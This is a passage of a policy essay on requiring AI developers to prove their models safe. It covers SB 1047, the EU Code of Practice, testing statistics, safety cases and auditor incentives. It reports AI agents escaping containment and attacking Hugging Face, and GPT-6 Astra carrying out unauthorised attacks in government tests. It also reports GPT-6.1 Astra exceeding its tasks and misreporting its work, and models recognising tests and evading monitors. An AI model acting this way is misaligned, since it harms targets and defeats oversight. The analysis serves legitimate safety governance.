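The exemption first became optional in April. The bill, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), authorised developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to. Legislators renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". In a letter from an industry coalition, the trade association SIIA (2024) called this "largely a shift in terminology". That was largely right, since a developer that did not want to certify its model could already have accepted the safeguards instead.

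The June changes were more substantial. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee thought it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist, and it saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all very large models as inherently risky. Developers of large but weak models therefore lost an easy way to exempt them.

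The committee also quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train it until it knew. This overstated the problem, because the exemption was optional. A developer could train without it under safeguards, then claim it after testing the finished model.

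The committee made the bill stricter in other respects. Its lawyers noticed that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model, so they replaced the word with a prohibition.

The final bill also changed what the developer had to compare its model with. An earlier version treated a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The committee observed that a robot that stabbed people might escape this definition, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The final bill instead has a narrower exclusion, for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

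In August, legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalties for perjury. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* records that they also changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the new phrase is a well-established common-law standard, so courts would have known how to apply it. But the change meant that developers would be judged on how they behaved rather than on what their evidence supported. A developer can behave carefully even when its tests are too poor to provide assurance.

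Another change weakened the burden less obviously, by no longer requiring developers to commit in advance to what would count as passing. The February version required a developer's protocol to identify test results that would be "sufficient" to exclude a hazardous capability. Under the text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August, the protocol had to identify only a testing procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care.

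To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with similar developers could have raised standards if one company tested thoroughly, but would have done little to raise them if all were lax.

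The final bill did not specify who had to prove that a model's risk was unreasonable. Under California's ordinary rules of evidence, an attorney general suing a developer would have had to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The bill required the developer to assess the model, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and hire an auditor every year. In effect, the developer had to produce evidence but the state bore the burden of persuasion, so the developer of the hypothetical model could probably have released it.

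The amendments also changed enforcement. In its July letter to the legislature, Anthropic had asked it to replace enforcement before any harm with liability for actual catastrophes. The amendments were meant to make the bill more palatable to the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In the final text, a developer would pay civil penalties for breaching its safety duties only if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, and the text did not require harm for that. A court might therefore have stopped a dangerous release if the attorney general learned of it in time, but the developer's first statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release.

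### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

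The first objection is a reason to cover more models and the second to cover fewer uses, but both support regulating by danger instead of size. The second is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. On the third, the testing and record-keeping that the bill required would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

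The veto message does not mention reasonable care, reasonable assurance or the burden of proof. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore poor evidence that reasonable care is too strict a standard for developers. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

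### Criteria that developers write themselves

Governments can also leave the choice of standard to developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that each has drawbacks. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Direct estimates of the risk of rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions, so they may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins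 and "good, not perfect" thresholds. This is sensible advice for a first attempt, but no single threshold could cover everything in their definition of intolerable risk, which extends from weapons to inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Seoul promise into a procedure. A provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market, has to take these steps:

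1. For each systemic risk, define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method.
3. Add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people might get around.
4. Apply the criteria to each risk and to all the risks together.
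5. Proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Providers may use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

On paper, this puts more of the burden on the developer than SB 1047's final text did, because a provider that cannot conclude that a risk is acceptable must not proceed. But the provider both chooses and applies the criteria.

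The hypothetical model shows how much freedom that leaves. Suppose its provider sets the unacceptable tier at a 10% success rate. The model succeeded in one of its 20 attempts, so it passes if the provider uses the observed rate of 5%. But the upper 95% confidence bound on its true success rate is 22%, so it fails if the provider uses that figure instead. The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin to account for this uncertainty but does not specify how large the margin must be. Two providers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same test and both claim to have followed the Code. Whether that matters in practice depends on how closely the EU's AI Office examines their justifications.

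### What a clean test can establish

The law could set a numerical standard, such as a failure rate of no more than one in a million, but testing can support such a figure only within narrow limits.

Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one use, where a failure is some harmful act that testers can recognise. If they run n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

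(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same equation gives the 29 clean attempts that would have cleared the hypothetical model at the 10% line.

Testers can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 failure-free trials, and below 1 in a million with 3 million. But if people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million still means 1,000 failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion failure-free trials.

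One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. Testers would need about 4,740 trials with only one failure to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

The confidence level affects the length of the test much less than the limit does. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, testers need 693 clean trials at 50% confidence, 2,995 at 95% and 4,603 at 99%. Raising the confidence from 50% to 99% makes the test less than seven times as long, but lowering the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million makes it about a thousand times as long. A drafter who wants a strict but achievable rule can therefore demand high confidence without requiring much more testing, but should be careful about lowering the limit by factors of ten.

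All these figures assume that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If testers write 100 prompts and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 trials but perhaps little more information than 100 trials would give, and 100 trials support a bound of only 3%. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, so a flaw that ordinary users would meet once in a million uses may occur every time for someone who has found the right wording, and that person can publish the wording.

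The difficulty is worse for a catastrophe, because nobody can run one as a trial. If a law limited the chance that a model causes a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, supporting that figure by experience alone would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, under unchanging conditions. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli similarly concluded in 1993 that engineers could not test flight software for long enough to demonstrate the reliability that lives depended on.

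Developers can try to shorten the test by dividing the risk into parts. A disaster might require a model to comply with a dangerous request, a filter to miss the answer and a monitor to miss the user. If each part goes through 300 trials without failing, each has a failure rate below about 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives a combined rate below about 1 in a million, from only 900 trials.

But the multiplication is valid only if the three parts fail independently. If one trick defeats all three, the risk could be 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times as high. Testing each part separately cannot show which figure is right. Most of the apparent safety therefore depends on an argument that the parts fail independently, which someone has to judge.

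A numerical limit suits harms that are frequent enough to count, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice. For catastrophes, it is often easier to show that a model lacks an ability the disaster would require. If experts try hard and cannot get the model through an essential early step, the developer does not need to run a million trials of the final step. Once a model can do every step, the developer can no longer use this kind of evidence and has to rely on safeguards.

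### Whether the rule is a ban in disguise

Critics object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, or even knows what such a proof would look like. If officials enforced the rule literally, it would in effect ban AI development. If they relaxed it, companies might satisfy it with thousands of pages of paperwork, or by proving something narrow that has little to do with the real danger.

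One reply is that proof means sufficient evidence, not certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz answered the bill's critics in *Guide to SB 1047* by explaining that under reasonable care "no one ever has to 'prove' anything", nor prevent every harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise denied that the bill was a ban or a licensing scheme. Both were right about SB 1047, but mainly because it required so little. Under a real burden of persuasion, a developer would have to prove its case and could fail to do so.

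Drug companies meet the burden of proving safety, but only for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses. The comparison with drugs is therefore stronger when legislation names the harms a developer must address, as SB 1047 did, than when it requires proof that a model is "safe".

Supporters can also reply that weak models would pass easily. Under SB 1047's limited duty exemption, as Mowshowitz described it in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a developer only had to point out that its model was behind the most capable non-hazardous models. The committee removed the exemption, citing the chamber's catch-22, and the bill lost its best answer to the charge that it was a ban.

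A future drafter could restore the exemption, but the comparison should cover the dangerous abilities themselves. General benchmarks can miss a specialised danger, since a model that is mediocre at most things might be excellent at designing viruses. Newsom's objection was partly about this risk.

Neither reply helps a developer whose model is more capable than anything cleared before. If the model could contribute to a catastrophe and nobody can show that its safeguards would hold, a strict rule would keep it off the market, perhaps for years. Some supporters regard this as the purpose of the rule. In their view, developers should not release a model that nobody can clear, and a law that allowed its release would not really place the burden of proof on the developer.

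That position is coherent, but its supporters have to justify the downsides of a ban, including lost medical benefits and the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead. They can fairly point out that a burden of proof differs from an ordinary ban because developers can lift the restriction by finding better evidence. That difference is real only if developers could obtain enough evidence. Before a legislature votes, its drafters could ask experts to describe results that would clear a highly capable model. If the experts cannot, the bill is a moratorium on such models, and legislators should debate it as one.

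## Presenting the evidence before training, internal use and release

Even if experts can describe results that would clear a highly capable model, the developer still has to explain why those results mean the model is safe, because test scores alone don't show that the tests covered the right dangers. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power give this explanation in a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They think safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate companies.

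### The parts of a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the engineers' method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. A safety case that follows their advice has these parts:

1. The claim. The chance that the system causes a catastrophe over a stated period is below a stated limit, for example 0.1%.
2. The setting. The developer describes the models, safeguards and staff involved, who will have access, and what it assumes about them, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights.
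3. The ways harm could occur. The developer breaks "no catastrophe" down into specific events that must not happen.
4. An argument against each. It explains why the event is unlikely, both for each part of the system alone and for the parts acting together.
5. The evidence. Test results, records and expert judgement support each step of the argument.
6. The conditions for withdrawal. The developer lists discoveries that would invalidate the case, and what it will do if one occurs.

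The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, so a safety case that examined one agent at a time could have missed the danger. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case expire after a set period, when the developer would have to justify the system again. Auditors would revoke approval sooner if new evidence undermined the safety case.

The list of possible harms is probably the weakest part, since a developer cannot argue against a danger that nobody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any such list will be incomplete, because a system that surpasses people may do things nobody could have expected. It says developers should estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if it exceeds the benefits. But without a list of specific dangers, developers would have little to base that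 estimate on except general optimism or pessimism.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also read a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. A good critic will find some of the dangers missing from the developer's case but cannot show that none are left.

### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose a legal duty for developers to make a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. They call this "affirmative safety". The regulator would choose the categories of risk and the thresholds. Without such a duty, a company can write a safety case voluntarily and then judge it itself.

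Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The table listing them gives no time period. A statute would have to specify whether they apply to each model or each year, because a company that releases ten models a year could otherwise take ten times the intended risk.

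Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman objected that NASA was reassured by earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged the seals without causing disaster. Similarly, a developer whose agents escape but do little harm has learned that its containment can fail, and should not count the limited harm as evidence of safety.

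They would accept three kinds of technical evidence:

- behavioural evidence, from what the model does in tests;
- cognitive evidence, from what happens inside it;
- developmental evidence, from how the developer trained it.

Developers would also submit evidence about their security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

Cognitive evidence, which comes from a model's inner workings, is attractive because a deceptive model and an honest one can give the same answers. Testers could check whether a tool can tell them apart by preparing 100 models that behave identically in the test, making an unknown number of them deceptive, and asking the developer to identify the deceptive ones. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no cognitive evidence that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

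### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer could use into four categories.

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | Testers overlooked an ability, or a way of using it |
| Control | The safeguards around the system prevent the harm | A user or the system gets past the safeguards |
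| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves differently in use than in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe | The adviser is mistaken or untrustworthy |

In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try the most harmful strategy available to them, and then shows that the strategy fails. The argument therefore does not depend on the model behaving well.

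Trustworthiness is harder to establish. Millions of users will try far more ways of misusing a model than any team of testers could, and an input too rare to appear in a test may still occur in use. A developer could address both problems by showing that its model is not just behaving well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably require fundamental advances in research. Deferring to an AI adviser raises the same difficulty, because the developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy.

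Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference. The burden of proof therefore grows as models improve, even if the law stays the same, because developers lose the easiest argument first. Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

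Specialists from older industries have also begun to examine this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the methods of safety assurance, the discipline that produced safety cases, to criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI.

### An example from biology

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public for six months. The developer claims that the model would not enable someone without specialist training to cause mass deaths with a biological agent. The model would run on the developer's servers, and its weights would stay secret.

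Biologists hired by the developer identify a dangerous stage that untrained people could not skip and at which they nearly always fail. The biologists then write harmless laboratory problems that require the same skill. Clymer and colleagues call such substitutes "proxy tasks". The developer argues that if a model cannot solve these problems, it could not guide anyone through the dangerous stage.

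Before testing, the developer commits to showing with 95% confidence that the model would solve fewer than 10% of such problems. Engineers train a copy of the model on expert solutions so that it does not fail merely because it refuses or lacks practice. The copy attempts 60 problems and solves none. By the 3/n calculation, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 5%, which meets the 10% limit.

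That result supports the claim only to the extent that four assumptions hold: the biologists chose the right stage, the problems measure the right skill, the training brought out what the model can do, and the testers were about as inventive as the people who will try to misuse the model over the next six months.

More testing would reduce the 5% figure, but it would not make these assumptions any safer. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the biologists chose the wrong stage and, if they did, a 1% chance that the model would contribute to a catastrophe. The risk from that mistake alone is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the example threshold of Wasil and colleagues. Testing the model on another 60,000 problems would reduce doubt about its success rate but would not change this risk.

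The developer would do better to hire a second group of biologists to test a different essential stage. If the two groups' mistakes were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%, and the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. That is still ten times too high, which suggests that such thresholds would be hard to meet.

The case would no longer hold if the developer retrained the model or gave it new tools, if someone stole the weights, or if new software built around the model raised its score above the limit. It would also no longer hold if the next version solved 25 of the 60 problems. The developer would then need a control argument, with evidence that its filters block dangerous answers and that its staff notice users who try to get around them. It could not use that argument if it published the weights, because anyone could then remove the filters.

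### The stage at which proof is due

A rule must also set when the developer has to present its case. Public release is the obvious moment, since that is when most people first encounter a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages risks covered by Californian and EU law, applies mainly to models released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

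Evidence presented only before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use. The July attack occurred during testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes new kinds of failure in a model that was trained for long tasks and used by employees on a limited scale. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

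Requiring evidence of safety before training would catch danger earlier, but the developer would have to provide evidence about a model that does not yet exist, as critics of California's SB 1047 complained. The developer can still test its security, study earlier models and run smaller experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used smaller runs to examine the model's behaviour and check its safeguards first.

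Small training runs provide useful but imperfect evidence about a large one, because a company pays for the large run expecting abilities that the small ones did not produce, and some of those abilities may be dangerous. Precautions also add expense and delay. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and said that stricter security had significantly delayed its research. In a post that August, it said many tasks involving its Astra models remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first.

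| Proof due before | Harm that a later gate would miss | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An escape or attack during training | Security tests, smaller runs, earlier models | The finished model may have new abilities |
| Internal use | Damage by agents working with company systems | Tests of the trained model in a sealed environment | Real work is longer and more varied than tests |
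| Release | Misuse by the public and accidents on a large scale | Earlier tests and experience from internal use | The public tries things that employees do not |

A legislature can choose more than one of these gates. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict what a model can reach. The model's own good behaviour matters more later, when it has wider access.

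This sequence suggests a sensible way to divide the burden of proof. Before starting training, a developer could be required to show that its containment would hold even if the model turned out to be dangerous. To continue past set points, it would also need evidence about how the partly trained model behaves. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. That is a demanding test for today's models, but a new model could be better at escaping than the ones used in the test.

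### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposes a training gate that would require developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI models gain unexpected abilities and are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

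Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
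4. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a new flaw that may invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

OpenAI would also give its internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and give auditors enough access to check it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the company wants developers to keep records that nobody can alter and to limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

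Each reviewer has a veto, so inconclusive evidence could be enough to stop a run, which resembles a burden of persuasion on the training team. But reviewers don't have to use their vetoes, and they all work for a company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He thinks full adoption would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

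Eight days before the proposal, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. In August, the company had said it expected staff to pause such activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The proposed automatic pause would help if nobody answered the alert, but the run would continue if staff acknowledged it and then spent two hours discussing it.

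### Promises that companies can withdraw

OpenAI's guidelines are part of a broader practice of self-regulation. In a frontier safety policy, a company describes how it will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. As METR described them in March 2025, the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient.

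These policies often focus on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that.

A company can also change its own conditions for pausing. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

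A reasonable defence of Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But a promise that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest, when companies also have the strongest reason to neglect safety. A company that reports its risks and continues regardless has accepted a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion. A law could apply the same duty to all competitors within a country, but not to foreign rivals.

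### How the evidence fails

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because a failure may reflect a poor prompt, too little training on the task or the wrong software around the model. Testers' mistakes are revealed when users or other researchers get the model to do what the original testers could not. A regulator could therefore require developers to record what they expect a model to be unable to do, and later count how often they were wrong.

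A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release. AISI placed the model in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards and counted how often it attacked targets outside the task. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

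In some runs, Astra continued even after AISI told it explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. AISI considered this a failure to follow instructions, but noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. Such awareness could produce a false alarm if the model treats the simulation as a harmless exercise and attacks more freely than it would in reality. It could also lead the model to behave better than usual because it suspects it is being judged, which could produce a false clearance.

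Testers can look for signs that a model recognises a test by making the scenario more realistic and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also read its reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Other evaluations fail because they are too easy. METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks cannot distinguish a model that manages 20 hours from one that manages 200. When models of clearly different ability all score near the top, a test has reached its ceiling and can no longer support an inability argument. A developer with the burden of proof would then need a harder test or a different argument.

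Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. But according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned in an open letter that such text could become opaque to human supervisors.

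OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI agreeing with the letter that preserving readable reasoning requires an industry-wide commitment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold.

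If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, control and trustworthiness arguments both lose evidence. Developers can measure the decline by giving monitors examples of known misbehaviour and counting how many they catch. A falling detection rate should count against continuing a training run, even if reported incidents are also falling, because the monitors may be missing more incidents.

All these problems are worse when the developer evaluates its own models. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next, says that two employees warned executives months before the summer's incidents that nobody was monitoring new models appropriately during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule, and the employees said that no extra security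 followed. A spokesman said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was well placed to see how deadlines affected the reports, though his opinion does not show that any particular report was wrong.

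Outside researchers can reduce the conflict of interest if they see enough of the evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine oversight and whether monitors would detect such reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

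### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's internal tests stopped at least one release. In late September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and that it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

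Jain said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also continue when it should stop and ask. A developer that tests only whether tasks get finished would record the added persistence as an improvement. OpenAI detected the problem because it also tested how the model behaved while working on them.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to meet a standard, and nobody had to prove that it would cause serious harm. A developer that carried the burden of proof would have to do the same. Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic with the stronger model, but OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model, so it may have lost only a few months' sales.

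Outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was a false alarm, or whether the standard was strict enough. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name them. A comparison with the previous model is also a poor substitute for a fixed limit, because a new model could do slightly better than its predecessor and still be dangerous. The predecessor here was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. It had carried out unauthorised attacks in more than a quarter of AISI's simulated runs.

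Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. A model that obeyed every user, including criminals, would be a harder case, because OpenAI would have to withhold a product that most customers wanted to buy.

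## Deciding who judges and what follows from inconclusive evidence

OpenAI judged its own model when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and American law would probably have allowed it to release the model instead. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers has to specify who decides whether they have met it and what happens if that person cannot tell. Bills that appear to require proof of safety often require only tests or documents. A bill requires proof only if it bars the developer from proceeding when the evidence is inconclusive.

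### Finding the default in a text

To apply the question, take the sentence that stops a release and imagine that an honest, competent test has settled nothing.

- If a developer may release a model only after showing that it is safe, the developer must wait.
- If officials may block a model only after showing that it is dangerous, the developer may proceed.
- If a developer may release a model after testing it and publishing the results, the developer may proceed whatever the results were.

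A duty to test, publish or hire an auditor is only a burden of production, so it does not decide an unclear case.

Some laws use a deadline to determine what happens if the regulator does not act. An American drug company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

Congress reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Until then, a manufacturer could start production 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. Now the agency must make a finding first. If it has too little information for a "reasoned evaluation", it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical. Few statutes specify so directly what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The drawback is that the agency has often missed its 90-day deadline,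 and manufacturers have to wait for its finding.

### Who could decide

The developer knows its model best but stands to lose the most money if the model is not judged safe. An outside auditor has less at stake, unless the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

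An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this pressure matters and that governments can reduce it. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a trial in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a common fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder than measuring a chimney again, because a second team may disagree with the first about what the model could do.

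Qualified auditors are also scarce. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, rating them on rigour and randomly assigning the top-rated ones to high-stakes cases.

An industry body could gather scarce experts in one place and pay them well. But if its members fund it, they can press for tests they expect to pass. Another proposal is for the government to license private regulators that compete for developers' business. Competition might produce better tests, or developers might choose the regulator that demands the least, so the licensing office would have to check the results.

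Government agencies have the authority that private bodies lack, but they may still depend on the companies they regulate for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed excessive delegation among other causes. Officials can also be too cautious, because the public notices the victims of a wrongly approved product more easily than the people who would have benefited from a delayed one. An agency that answers to a president may also favour the president's friends.

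Judges are better protected from political pressure and have to give reasons for their decisions. But few could assess a dispute about how well testers drew out a model's abilities. They also hear only the cases that someone brings.

Most proposals combine several judges, and the effect depends on whether any one of them can stop a model or all must agree. Suppose an evaluator, an agency and a court each recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

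| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to stop a model | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any one of them can stop a model | 99% | 27% |

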